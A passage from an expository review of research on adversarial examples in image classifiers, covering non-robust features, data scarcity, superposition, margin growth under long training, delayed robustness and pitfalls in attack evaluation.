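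The sampling method makes the largest figures hard to interpret. Uniform random noise varies equally in all directions, so its participation ratio is close to the maximum. If the network reaches 90% confidence after a slight change, the sample is still almost identical to the starting noise, and the collection has nearly the same dimension as that noise. A figure of 3,060 may therefore mainly show that the set lies close to random noise everywhere. This closeness is important, but it is nearly the same thing as the network's vulnerability, so it can't count as an independent cause of it. The same problem affects the paper's finding that random images lie closer to sets with more dimensions.

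Salvatore and colleagues also model the set as a randomly placed ellipsoid. As the ellipsoid's dimension rises from low to full, the expected squared distance from a random point falls from about 500 to about 50. An L∞ budget of 8/255 allows a squared distance of at most 3, so an attacker usually cannot reach even the full-dimensional ellipsoid.

The correlation across the 18 networks is still informative because it links robustness to how a network classifies inputs far from any photograph. But it doesn't show whether lower dimension causes robustness. Adversarial training could reduce the dimension of these sets as a side effect of moving the boundary away from the training images. Testing for a causal effect would require reducing the dimension directly, without training on attacks, and then measuring robust accuracy.

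## Why training data rewards patterns that a small change can reverse

Geometry explains how errors can lie close to nearly every image, but not why a trained network reacts so strongly to particular faint patterns, or why separately trained networks react to the same ones. One possible explanation is that these patterns help predict the correct label. Suppose a texture too faint for people to see is more common in photographs of cats than of dogs. A network trained only to get the labels right will use it, and an attacker who adds the texture to a picture of a dog can change the network's answer. If this explanation is right, adversarial examples come partly from the data, even though training has worked as intended.

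### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) made this idea precise in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as how furry the pictured object is. For simplicity, they use two classes, with label y = +1 or −1, and scale every feature to have mean zero and variance one.

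A feature is *useful* if it correlates with the label:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0,

where E is the average over the data. It is *robust* if it still correlates with the label after an attacker has made the worst change δ that the budget allows:

E[min_δ y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

A *non-robust feature*, in the sense that matters here, meets the first condition but not the second.

A simple classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results, and chooses a class by the sign of the total. In ordinary training, putting weight on a feature lowers the loss to the extent that the feature is useful, whether or not it is robust. Adversarial training penalises non-robust features because it measures the loss after the attack.

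### When the best classifier is the fragile one

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a task that shows how much a classifier can gain from features that a small change can reverse. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features is drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η = 3/√d. If d is 10,000, η is 0.03, and each weak feature has the same sign as y only 51.2% of the time.

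The average of the weak features is far more reliable. Its mean is still ηy, but its standard deviation is only 1/√d, so the mean lies three standard deviations on the correct side of zero. The average therefore has the right sign with probability

P(Z > −3) = 99.87%,

where Z is a standard normal variable. This beats the strong feature's 95%, so a classifier that minimises its errors will rely on the weak features.

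An attacker who can change every feature by up to 2η, here 0.06, can shift each weak feature against the label and move its mean from ηy to −ηy. The average then has the right sign with probability P(Z > 3) = 0.13%. The strong feature is either +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 cannot reverse its sign, and a classifier that used it alone would still be right 95% of the time.

A more sophisticated classifier would have the same problem. Suppose a classifier is right on 99% of unaltered inputs. The strong feature is wrong on 5% of inputs, so the classifier must follow the weak features on at least four-fifths of those. When the strong feature is right, an attack can create the same conflict by making the weak features look just as they do in the other class, while the strong feature still indicates the true label. The classifier will usually follow the weak features and be wrong, so its robust accuracy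 is at most 0.95 × 1/5 = 19%. In general, if the strong feature is right with probability p and the classifier's error rate on unaltered inputs is δ, its robust accuracy is at most δp/(1 − p).

More data would not help, as Tsipras and colleagues proved for a standard type of linear classifier and slightly stronger weak features, with η at least 4/√d. Minimising the ordinary loss over the whole distribution, as if the data were unlimited, gives a clean accuracy above 99% and a robust accuracy below 1%. Minimising the loss under attack makes both accuracies equal to p. Tsipras and colleagues also trained ordinary linear classifiers on MNIST using only the features that correlated best with the label. These classifiers were fairly robust without any attack in training, and adding weaker features raised clean accuracy but lowered robustness.

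A non-robust feature can predict the class well on its own. Ilyas and colleagues analyse two classes that follow normal distributions with opposite means and the same variances. If the features are independent, the most accurate classifier gives each one a weight equal to its mean divided by its variance. For example, one feature might have mean ±1 and standard deviation 1, and another mean ±0.1 and standard deviation 0.05. Using the first alone gives 84% accuracy, and using the second alone gives 98% because it hardly varies within a class. Their weights are 1 and 40. Using both gives 98.7% accuracy, but moving the second feature by 0.2 towards the other class reduces this to 9%. An attacker limited to changes of a fixed size can move either feature by 0.2, which is a fifth of a standard deviation for the first feature but four standard deviations for the second.

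In Tsipras and colleagues' task, accuracy and robustness conflict because the strong feature is sometimes wrong. This conflict may not arise with photographs. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) reports that images from different classes so rarely lie close together that the standard test sets contain no such pairs, and concludes that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification. A classifier that is both accurate and robust may well exist, but ordinary training need not find it. Ilyas and colleagues describe a task for which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, yet training with any standard loss produces one that is accurate but fragile.

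### Changing only the data

To test whether real photographs contain both kinds of feature, Ilyas and colleagues tried to build a version of CIFAR-10 that contained mainly robust ones. They proceeded as follows:

1. Train a network adversarially, with an L2 budget of 0.5.
2. For each training image x, pick another training image at random as a starting point.
3. Change the starting image by gradient descent, over 1,000 steps, until it produces nearly the same values as x in the network's last layer before the class scores.
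4. Give the result the label of x.
5. Train a new network on these images in the ordinary way, and test it on the normal test set.

The starting image's label is unrelated to the label of x, so whatever remains of the starting image does not help predict the new label. The useful features should be those the adversarially trained network relied on. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in step 1.

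| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on CIFAR-10 | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, on CIFAR-10 | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, on the "robust" images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, on the control images | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing only the data raised robust accuracy at the smaller budget from about 4% to 48%, so the ordinary loss and the architecture do not make a network this fragile regardless of the data. The images could in principle have contained a copy of the first network's weights, but networks with a different architecture gave the same results.

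Ilyas and colleagues measured these robust accuracies with PGD and found that using up to 2,500 steps and a second attack loss made little difference. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) later rebuilt the "robust" images with a smaller network and tested them with AutoAttack. Robust accuracy was about 19% at an L2 budget of 0.5, close to the original figure, but only 12.37% at an L∞ budget of 4/255. The images therefore give some robustness, but far less than adversarial training does. They also cannot replace adversarial training, because making them requires an adversarially trained network.

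### Learning from pictures that look mislabelled

The second experiment removes the useful robust features instead:

1. Train a network on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way.
2. For each training image, choose a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule that always moves to the next class in the list.
3. Use 100 steps of PGD, with an L2 budget of 0.5, to make the network assign the image to the target class.
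4. Replace the label with the target class.
5. Train a new network on these images, and test it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

Under the fixed rule, every training picture labeled "cat" is a photograph of a bird with an almost invisible perturbation. To a person, all the labels in that set are wrong. Ilyas and colleagues also ran the experiment on larger ImageNet photographs, sorted into nine groups such as dogs, birds and insects, and limited each perturbation to an L2 norm of 3.

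| Training set | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 test images | Accuracy on normal ImageNet test images, nine groups |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would be right about 10% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 11% on the nine groups. The new network was not trained on any picture labelled "cat" that a person would call a cat, but it recognised real cats and the other classes far better than chance.

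Training on the perturbed images helped the second network classify real photographs, which would not have happened if the perturbations had merely exploited quirks of the first network. In that case, under the fixed rule, the second network would have learned the visible pattern in its training set and called birds "cats". Ilyas and colleagues checked for this by shifting the labels of the test images in the same way. The network's answers matched the shifted labels only 16.2% of the time, compared with 43.7% for the true ones. When they instead made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network, whose answers a small change rarely alters, the new network matched the shifted labels 65.5% of the time and the true labels 5.8% of the time.

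The experiment therefore shows that the pattern that pushes a network towards "cat" also occurs in real photographs of cats, strongly enough to identify many of them. This would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Two networks that learn from similar data can pick up the same fragile pattern, and changing it then misleads both. When Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-target images, the original network's adversarial examples most often misled the architectures that had learned most from those images.

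Gabriel Goh, in a response to the paper in the journal *Distill*, found a weakness in the random-target version. Random labels have no correlation with the visible content, so even a slight change to a robust feature can create one. For example, if a feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, moving it by 0.1 towards each target class leaves it robust but makes it slightly informative about the new labels. Some of the 63.3% could come from this. In the fixed-target version, the robust features are associated with the wrong class and a small change cannot reverse that association, so the 43.7% is better evidence even though it is lower.

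Goh also showed that the formal definition is too broad. Combining a useless fragile pattern with a useful robust one gives a feature that predicts the label and that a small change can reverse, even though its predictive part is robust. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, agreed, but pointed out that such features could not have produced their result. The attack would have reversed only the useless part, leaving the predictive part paired with the wrong label, and a network trained on those images would have failed on normal photographs.

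### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

In another response, Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples without any useful pattern of this kind. He trained a ResNet-18 to attack and ten more networks that differed only in their random starting weights. His version of PGD lowers the sum of two losses,

L(f, x, target class) + average over the ten networks fᵢ of L(fᵢ, x, correct class),

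so that the image misleads the attacked network f while the other ten still classify it correctly. Patterns that all the networks share raise the second loss, so the search has to rely on peculiarities of f.

Within an L∞ budget of 8/255, these images misled f 98.6% of the time, about as often as ordinary PGD images did (99.6%). But they misled a newly trained network into giving the same wrong answer only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for PGD images. When Nakkiran repeated the fixed-target experiment with them, the new network scored 2.5% on the true labels and 75.9% on the shifted ones, which showed that it had learned from the visible content and nothing from the perturbations.

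In Nakkiran's comparison using ordinary PGD images, the new network matched the true labels 23.7% of the time and the shifted ones 40.4% with the L∞ budget. With an L2 budget of 2.5, it matched them 33.2% and 27.3% of the time, respectively. Non-robust features were informative in both cases, but with the L∞ budget the network relied more on features a person can see. Which kind it relies on more when the two conflict thus depends on the type and size of the perturbation.

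Training can create fragility even when the data contain no fragile pattern, as Nakkiran showed with an artificial task. The images are entirely black or entirely white, apart from a little noise in each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple linear classifier would withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 such images for 20 epochs, until it fitted 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 was then enough to change its classification of almost every test image. The network had been robust after one epoch. Fitting the wrong labels requires scores that change sharply over short distances, which Nakkiran suggests destroyed the robustness.

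Engstrom and colleagues accepted these results and said they had never meant to claim that useful features cause all adversarial examples. Their thesis was that "adversarial examples will not just go away as we fix bugs in our models." They added that Nakkiran's images neither transfer nor teach another network anything, as one would expect if transfer depends on shared useful features. Useful features and bugs therefore both cause adversarial examples. Removing one cause would leave the other, and neither set of experiments measures how much each contributes to an ordinary network's fragility.

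### Fragile patterns outside supervised learning, and inside robust ones

Li and colleagues doubt that non-robust features are useful in any deep sense. They made a CIFAR-10 training set from an ordinary network's features, like the control images in the first experiment above, and trained networks on it with three methods that do not use labels. One trains the network to match two altered versions of the same image, another to fill in missing patches, and the third to remove noise. The researchers then trained a linear classifier on what each network had learned, and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached on the original photographs.

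In the worst case, non-robust features kept 30.7% of the original accuracy, while robust features kept 79.1%. Adversarial examples transferred well between different architectures trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one training method.

Part of this gap could come from how the images were made. Each still looks much like its random starting image, with only a faint pattern linking it to its label. A method that ignores labels gains little from representing that pattern when the visible content is so much stronger. The result is good evidence that non-robust features are of limited use for learning about images in general, but it does not show that they fail to predict labels. A classifier trained on labels will still gain by using them.

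Robust and fragile features may also be harder to separate than their definitions suggest. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) distinguishes fragile patterns that are accidents of a dataset from fragile patterns that are part of something a person would recognise, as the texture of a dog's nose is part of a dog. A network could have a fragile feature that responds to that texture and a robust feature that responds to the whole dog.

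One test combined two experiments by Ilyas and colleagues. Networks learned from perturbed images with seemingly wrong labels, in which only non-robust features were useful, and were then tested on images rebuilt to contain only robust features. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, accuracy should have been no better than chance. On CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, networks trained with random targets scored 21% to 23%. Those trained with fixed targets, which rule out the leakage that Goh described, scored only 11% to 14%. On ImageNet photographs sorted into nine groups, networks trained with fixed targets scored 22% to 24%, about twice the chance level.

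Fragile patterns overlap with the features people recognise, although there is little evidence of this on CIFAR-10. Some of what looks like static in an adversarial perturbation may therefore be fragments of recognisable things. The overlap also means that researchers cannot always remove the fragile patterns from a dataset without changing the rest.

### When there are too few examples

A network may also be fragile because it has seen too few images to learn the robust features well. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied a task in which one example is enough for high clean accuracy but far from enough for robustness. Each input has d values, and inputs of class y = ±1 are scattered around yθ, where θ is an unknown vector of length √d. A typical entry of θ therefore has size about 1, while the noise in each value has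 a standard deviation σ of order d^(1/4), which is much larger than 1 when d is large.

The simplest way to learn is from a single example x with label y, using yx as the weights of a linear classifier. Each weight is the correct entry of θ plus a larger random error. On a new input, the correct parts all move the score in the right direction and add up to about d. The errors mostly cancel because their signs are random. The classifier is therefore right at least 99% of the time if σ is a small enough multiple of d^(1/4).

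An attacker prevents the cancellation by changing every value by ε against the sign of its weight. The d weights are typically about σ in size, so this shifts the score by roughly εσd, which exceeds d once ε is larger than roughly d^(−1/4). Averaging n examples counters this by dividing the error in each weight by √n. Reducing the error to the size of the correct entries takes about σ² examples, or on the order of √d. Ignoring constants, that would be about 55 examples for a task with as many values as a CIFAR-10 image.

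Schmidt and colleagues proved that no other learning method does much better. Any method trained on fewer than ε²√d/log d examples, up to a constant factor, has a robust accuracy of around one half, no better than always giving the same answer.

The number of training examples needed for robustness depends heavily on the type of data. If every value is either −1 or +1, rounding to the nearer one undoes any change smaller than 1, and one example can be enough for robustness as well as ordinary accuracy. MNIST digits are nearly like this, and adding a fixed layer that approximates such rounding greatly reduced the number of images a network needed for robustness. On CIFAR-10, the same layer made no real difference.

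Experiments on photographs also suggest that resisting attacks takes more training data than classifying clean images. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified its training images correctly even under attack. On test images, its accuracy was about 87% without an attack but only 47% under attack. On a set of more than 600,000 pictures of house numbers, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer training images than accuracy under attack did.

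Ilyas and colleagues see this as compatible with their account. If robust training has to discard the non-robust features, each image contains less usable information, so it needs more images. But a shortage of data cannot be the whole explanation, because a network could not learn to recognise cats from random errors in another network's weights.

### Superposition

A more recent explanation is based on how networks store features. A layer with n numbers can have only n directions at right angles to each other, but it can represent many more features if their directions overlap slightly. Researchers call this superposition. It works as long as features are sparse, meaning only a few are active in any one image. For example, *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) points out that the ImageNet version of ResNet-18 computes scores for 1,000 classes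 from just 512 numbers.

The price is interference. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction fᵢ, then reading off feature j gives

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ⟨fᵢ, fⱼ⟩, summed over all other features i,

where ⟨fᵢ, fⱼ⟩ measures how much the two directions overlap. Suppose that every overlap is 0.04 in size, some positive and some negative. With five other features active at strength 1, the interference is typically about 0.09, which is harmless. But if an attacker slightly activates 200 features, each at a strength of 0.1, and picks the signs so that every contribution has the same direction, the interference is 200 × 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.8. The network then reads feature j as almost fully present, although it is absent. This is the same kind of accumulation as in a linear classifier with many pixels, except that it happens among a network's internal features.

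*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) builds on earlier work with toy models, in which this mechanism made attacks possible. The paper argues that an attacker can exploit it at every layer, because unwanted activations in one layer become the input to the next. This explanation competes with that of Ilyas and colleagues in one respect, because a feature could be perfectly robust in the data and still become fragile by overlapping with other features inside the network. Superposition alone does not explain the second experiment. Training on perturbations that exploit overlaps in one network should help another network classify real photographs only if the two arrange their features in similar ways, or if the overlapping features are themselves informative.

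The two accounts can also be parts of one explanation. According to *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), experiments in 2025 found less superposition in adversarially trained networks but did not explain why. The 2026 paper proposes that adversarial training makes a network abandon non-robust features, so it has fewer features to store and they overlap less. In its experiments, which varied how sparse the features were, adversarially trained models consistently dropped more features than ordinary ones. The dropped features had interfered more with others on average. The remaining features tended to form pairs pointing in opposite directions, which keeps interference with all other features low.

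This supports a link between robustness and superposition, but it is harder to establish which causes the other, because adversarial training changes both which features a network uses and how it stores them. A stronger test would reduce the overlap between features while keeping the features themselves and the ordinary loss the same, then measure accuracy under a strong attack.

### What the accounts predict about further ordinary training

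The accounts differ most clearly on the expected effect of more training steps and more training images. The entries for superposition are inferences from the mechanism, not published predictions.

| Cause of fragility | More steps on the same images | More ordinary images |
|---|---|---|
| Useful non-robust features | No gain, because using them lowers the loss | No gain, even with unlimited data in the task of Tsipras and colleagues |
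| Fitting wrong labels | Robustness falls as the network fits them | Possible gain, if the network no longer fits each wrong label |
| Too few examples | No gain, because the images contain no new information | Gain, but only with far more images than clean accuracy needs |
| Superposition | No gain unless the network drops features or spreads them farther apart | Unclear, because new images may also bring new features to store |

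The biggest disagreement is over whether more data alone can make a classifier robust. In the task Schmidt and colleagues studied, averaging more examples eventually produces a robust classifier, even without adversarial examples in training. This never happens in the task Tsipras and colleagues studied, because the fragile features would still be the best predictors with unlimited data. Photographs could resemble the first task for some features and the second for others, so more data might improve robustness up to a point and then stop helping.

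No row of the table predicts that more training steps on the same images will raise robust accuracy by default, and one predicts that they will lower it. If robust accuracy did rise during long ordinary training, the network would have to change in some way that its accuracy on unaltered images does not reveal, such as which features it relies on or how it stores them.

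## Training longer on the same ordinary images

An image classifier often gets every training image right long before training ends. Its weights keep changing after that because the loss is still above zero. Theorists have proved that this extra training enlarges a kind of safety margin, and in experiments published in 2024, ordinary networks became robust after very long training. But theorists have also proved that on some data the same process produces a fragile network even though a robust one exists.

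### Why the weights keep changing

Take a network that distinguishes two classes with a single output, which is positive for one class and negative for the other. Let q be the output multiplied by the correct label, +1 or −1. The network is right when q is positive, and a larger q means greater confidence. In this case cross-entropy becomes the logistic loss,

log(1 + e^(−q)),

whose slope is −1/(1 + e^q). The slope is −0.0067 at q = 5 and −0.000045 at q = 10. It never reaches zero, so gradient descent keeps raising q, ever more weakly, on images that the network already classifies correctly.

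Training can raise q in two ways. The first is to make all the weights larger. In a ReLU network with L layers and no bias terms (constants added to a unit's total), doubling every weight multiplies every score by 2^L, or 16 in a network with four layers. This lowers the loss but changes no decision on any image, so every adversarial example remains. The second way is to change the weights relative to each other, which moves the decision boundary. The *normalised margin* isolates this second effect:

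γ = q_min / ‖θ‖^L,

where q_min is the smallest q on any training image and ‖θ‖ is the length of the list of all weights. Scaling the weights leaves γ unchanged.

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved that this margin tends to grow once the network has fitted its training data. They worked with a smoothed version,

γ̃ = log(1/ℒ) / ‖θ‖^L,

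where ℒ is the sum of e^(−q) over the N training images. If ℒ is below 1, every term in the sum is below 1, so every training image is on the correct side. From then on γ̃ never falls. It differs from γ by at most log N / ‖θ‖^L, and this gap disappears as the weights grow without limit. The proof covers the exponential, logistic and cross-entropy losses. It requires that multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the scores by a fixed power of that constant, which rules out most bias terms. For ReLU networks it also assumes *gradient flow*, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

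Lyu and Li also showed that, as training continues, the proportions between the weights approach a point that satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for the largest margin. Any maximum must meet these conditions, but a point can meet them without having the largest margin.

Progress towards that point is slow. The length of the weights eventually grows like (log t)^(1/L), where t is the training time and L is the number of layers. With four layers, doubling the length means multiplying log t by 16, so a length reached after 100 steps would take about 10³² steps to double. On MNIST, Lyu and Li trained a small convolutional network at a constant learning rate. It fitted the training set after about 100 epochs, and its margin was still rising slowly after 10,000. They then made the learning rate roughly inversely proportional to the loss, so that the steps did not shrink with the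 gradient. The final margin was more than six times larger. The loss fell to about 10⁻⁸⁸², far below the smallest positive number that standard computer arithmetic can store, so they had to compute it relative to its value in the previous epoch.

### What the larger margin did for robustness

Lyu and Li saved this network at five points during training and measured its robustness with the attack from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, which searches for the smallest L2 change that causes an error. That attack uses differences between class scores instead of cross-entropy, so its gradient should not vanish when the loss is tiny.

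| Epochs | Training loss | Normalised margin | Clean accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0000565 | 99.3% |
| 75 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.0000950 | 99.3% |
| 107 | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.000130 | 99.3% |
| 935 | 10⁻¹²⁰ | 0.000461 | 99.2% |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁸⁸² | 0.00118 | 99.1% |

On the training images, robust accuracy rose from each saved network to the next for L2 budgets below about 0.3 (a change of about 0.01 per pixel if spread evenly over the image). At larger budgets, the first four networks still improved in order. The last was clearly better than the first, but at some budgets it was little or no better than the ones in between. On test images, the five networks differed noticeably only at budgets above 0.2.

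Longer training therefore helped somewhat, but on an easy dataset and with a learning rate schedule that nobody uses in practice. The gain was also much smaller than the growth in the margin would suggest. The margin grew by a factor of 2.6 between epochs 935 and 10,000, but this had little effect on robustness at the larger budgets.

The theory allows this discrepancy. If the weights are rescaled to length one and β is the most that q can change per unit of distance in image space, then an image with normalised margin γ is at least γ/β from the nearest error. Training raises γ, but the theorem does not rule out a rise in β as well. If both double, the guaranteed distance stays the same. Lyu and Li suggest that such a change in β may explain their results, and that limiting β during training might help.

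### A large margin with errors close by

The more fragile of two networks can even have the larger margin. In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) studied two-class classifiers with one hidden layer of ReLU units. Each training input has d values and length √d, and any two inputs are nearly perpendicular.

Suppose there are 1,000 training inputs, 500 in each class, all exactly perpendicular to one another. Each has d = 3,072 values and a length of √d, or about 55.4. Vardi and colleagues construct a robust network by giving every training input xⱼ its own hidden unit, which multiplies the incoming values by 2xⱼ/d, adds up the results and subtracts 1. For xⱼ itself the total is 2 − 1 = 1. For any other training input it is 0 − 1 = −1, which the ReLU turns into zero. The output layer then adds or subtracts the unit's value, depending on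 the label of xⱼ. A perturbation of length √d/4, or about 13.9, changes each unit's total by at most one half, so no unit switches on or off and the network still classifies every training input correctly.

Now compare a network with only two hidden units. The first unit's weights are the sum of all the positive training inputs, divided by d. The second unit's weights are the same for the negative class. For a positive training input, the first unit gives 1 and the second gives 0. The network's output is the difference between the two, so it also classifies every training input correctly with q = 1.

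An attacker can fool the network by taking a positive input, subtracting slightly more than a thousandth of each positive training input, and adding the same fraction of each negative one. The first unit's output falls from 1 to just under one half and the second's rises from 0 to just over one half, so the network classifies the input as negative. Because the thousand small changes are perpendicular, their combined length is only about √(d/1,000), or 1.75.

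| | One unit per input | Two units |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest q on the training inputs | 1 | 1 |
| Squared length of the weights | about 2,000 | about 2.3 |
| Normalised margin | 0.0005 | 0.43 |
| L2 change needed to alter an answer | more than 13.9 | about 1.75 |

Both networks fit the data equally well, but the fragile one does so with far smaller weights. Its normalised margin is more than 800 times larger, so a process that increases the margin should tend to move towards the fragile network.

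Vardi and colleagues proved that the problem is general in this setting. If a network meets the KKT conditions, the weights of each hidden unit are a weighted sum of the training inputs that activate it. Inputs whose label matches the sign of the unit's effect on the output have positive coefficients, and the rest have negative ones. A small step away from all the inputs of one class and towards all those of the other therefore changes every active unit's contribution to the output in the direction the attacker wants. These changes add up, as the effects of changing thousands of pixels do in a linear classifier. With m training inputs and classes of similar size, a perturbation on the order of √(d/m) is enough to change the predicted class.

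The result holds for any number of hidden units and any starting weights, provided that the loss goes to zero. More training steps do not help, because training converges toward a fragile network. The same perturbation works on every training input, with its sign reversed for the other class. This perturbation depends only on the training data, so it works against every network of this kind that gradient flow can produce from those data, which proves that adversarial perturbations can transfer between separately trained networks.

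The assumptions are far from ordinary image classification, however. The theorem requires

m ≤ (d + 1) / (3(s + 1)),

where s is the largest inner product between two training inputs, ignoring its sign. With 3,072 values per input, this allows 1,024 perpendicular inputs, but only about eight if they point in random directions. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and photographs are strongly correlated. Vardi and colleagues relax the condition by counting only the inputs that lie exactly at the margin. In experiments with artificial datasets much larger than the number of dimensions, the same small perturbation still changed the labels of almost all inputs. Even so, the proof covers only two-layer networks, L2 perturbations and the limit of infinitely long training.

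In 2023, Spencer Frei and colleagues studied data that form clusters whose centres are nearly perpendicular. They proved that gradient flow on two-layer ReLU networks finds solutions that classify new inputs well but are vulnerable to small L2 perturbations, even though robust networks exist. In 2024, Hancheng Min and René Vidal studied similar data but replaced the ReLU with a polynomial version of it. Gradient flow then led to a network that was both accurate and robust. At least in theory, then, ordinary training can find the robust solution when the units suit the structure of the data.

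### Delayed robustness

The strongest claim that longer training removes adversarial examples comes from experiments in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2024). The paper extends research on *grokking*, in which a network fits its training data early but starts to classify test data correctly only much later. Researchers first saw this in small networks learning arithmetic. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, argue that grokking hardly occurs in practical applications, and that on other kinds of data researchers have had to induce it with unusually large starting weights. Humayun and colleagues instead used normal starting weights, let test accuracy level off as usual, and tested whether robust accuracy would rise afterwards.

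Throughout training, they attacked the test images with PGD, always using the model's current weights. The L∞ budgets were 0.03, 0.06, 0.10, 0.13, 0.16 and 0.20, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The smallest budget is just under the usual 8/255, and the largest is 51/255. The attack used a step size of 0.0156 and took 100 steps on MNIST and 10 on the other images.

A ResNet-18 without batch normalisation, trained on CIFAR-10, began to resist these attacks after about 10,000 training steps. By 200,000 steps its robust accuracy was almost equal to its clean accuracy. With batches of 64 images, 200,000 steps would be 256 passes through the training set. Humayun and colleagues call this *delayed robustness*. They also observed it in a fully connected network trained on 1,000 MNIST digits, convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a ResNet-18 on Imagenette, a ten-class subset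 of ImageNet.

Their explanation concerns the regions of image space within which a ReLU network is exactly linear. The border between two regions is where some unit switches on or off. To measure how many borders lie near an image, they place points around it in 25 perpendicular directions, usually at a distance of 0.005, and count the units that are on for some of the points and off for others. They call this count the *local complexity*.

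In their experiments, local complexity usually fell at first, rose until the network had fitted its training images, and then fell again. Robust accuracy rose during this last phase. In images of a two-dimensional slice through the input space, the borders moved away from the training digits and gathered around the decision boundary. For one MNIST network, two patches near the decision boundary contained 123,156 and 88,362 regions, while two patches of the same area away from it contained 33,273 and 32,018. Humayun and colleagues call this movement *region migration*. They think it makes the network smoother around the data, but they have no theoretical explanation of why it happens, or why it happens so late.

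Larger batches, more units per layer, more layers and more training data all made robustness appear earlier in training. Random labels delayed the migration of regions, which fits the idea that the network first has to finish memorising. Weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, sped up or slowed down region migration depending on its strength.

Batch normalisation had the largest effect. It subtracts the average of each unit's total over the current batch of images, divides by the standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. With it, delayed robustness on CIFAR-10 either did not occur or came much later, in both the ResNet-18 and a simpler convolutional network. Humayun and colleagues attribute this to the subtraction of the average, which places each unit's border as close as possible to the data and works against region migration. Because the standard ResNet-18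 includes batch normalisation, their results imply that it develops delayed robustness much later or not at all.

Having few nearby borders cannot fully explain robustness. A linear classifier has no such borders, so its local complexity is zero everywhere, yet small perturbations can make linear classifiers misclassify nearly every digit. Robustness also requires that the network's output change slowly within each region or that the decision boundary be far away. In addition, Humayun and colleagues usually counted borders at a distance of only 0.005, while a perturbation that changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.03 has an L2 length of 1.66, more than 300 times as large. However, they found similar trends over larger neighbourhoods.

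### Robust networks or failing attacks

The reported gain is large enough to be a reason to examine the attack. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained on PGD images lost nearly half its accuracy under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. If a ResNet-18 trained on unaltered images really lost almost no accuracy at a similar budget, ordinary training would protect against the attack far better than adversarial training does.

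A ten-step attack is fairly weak, especially at the larger budgets. Ten steps of 0.0156 move a colour value by at most 0.156, so an attack that starts from the original image cannot use up a budget of 0.16 or 0.20. Long training creates a harder problem because it keeps raising the scores, and rounding can then hide the gradient. In single-precision arithmetic, the usual kind for neural networks, the probability of the correct class rounds to exactly 1 once its score is about 17 higher than the others. The correct class then no longer contributes to the gradient. At a lead of about 100, the probabilities of the other classes round to zero too, and the whole gradient vanishes.

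Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, showed how completely this can mislead an evaluation. They examined a proposed defence that adds a penalty to push the hidden units into their flat, saturated range. With small three-layer networks, they got these results:

| Network | Clean accuracy | One-step attack | One-step attack with stabilised gradient |
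|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid units, ordinary | 98% | 2.5% | not needed |
| Sigmoid units, saturated | 97.2% | 96.6% | 1.7% |
| ReLU units, ordinary | 98.7% | 0.2% | not needed |
| ReLU units, saturated | 98.1% | 98.0% | 8.4% |

In the saturated sigmoid network, the gradient was zero at every pixel for 97.9% of the images, so the attack left them unchanged and the network still classified them correctly. To repair the attack, Brendel and Bethge computed the gradient with less steep sigmoid units, which hardly changed the activations. For the ReLU network, which saturated in the final step of converting scores to probabilities, they scaled down the scores. They then tested the resulting images on the original networks.

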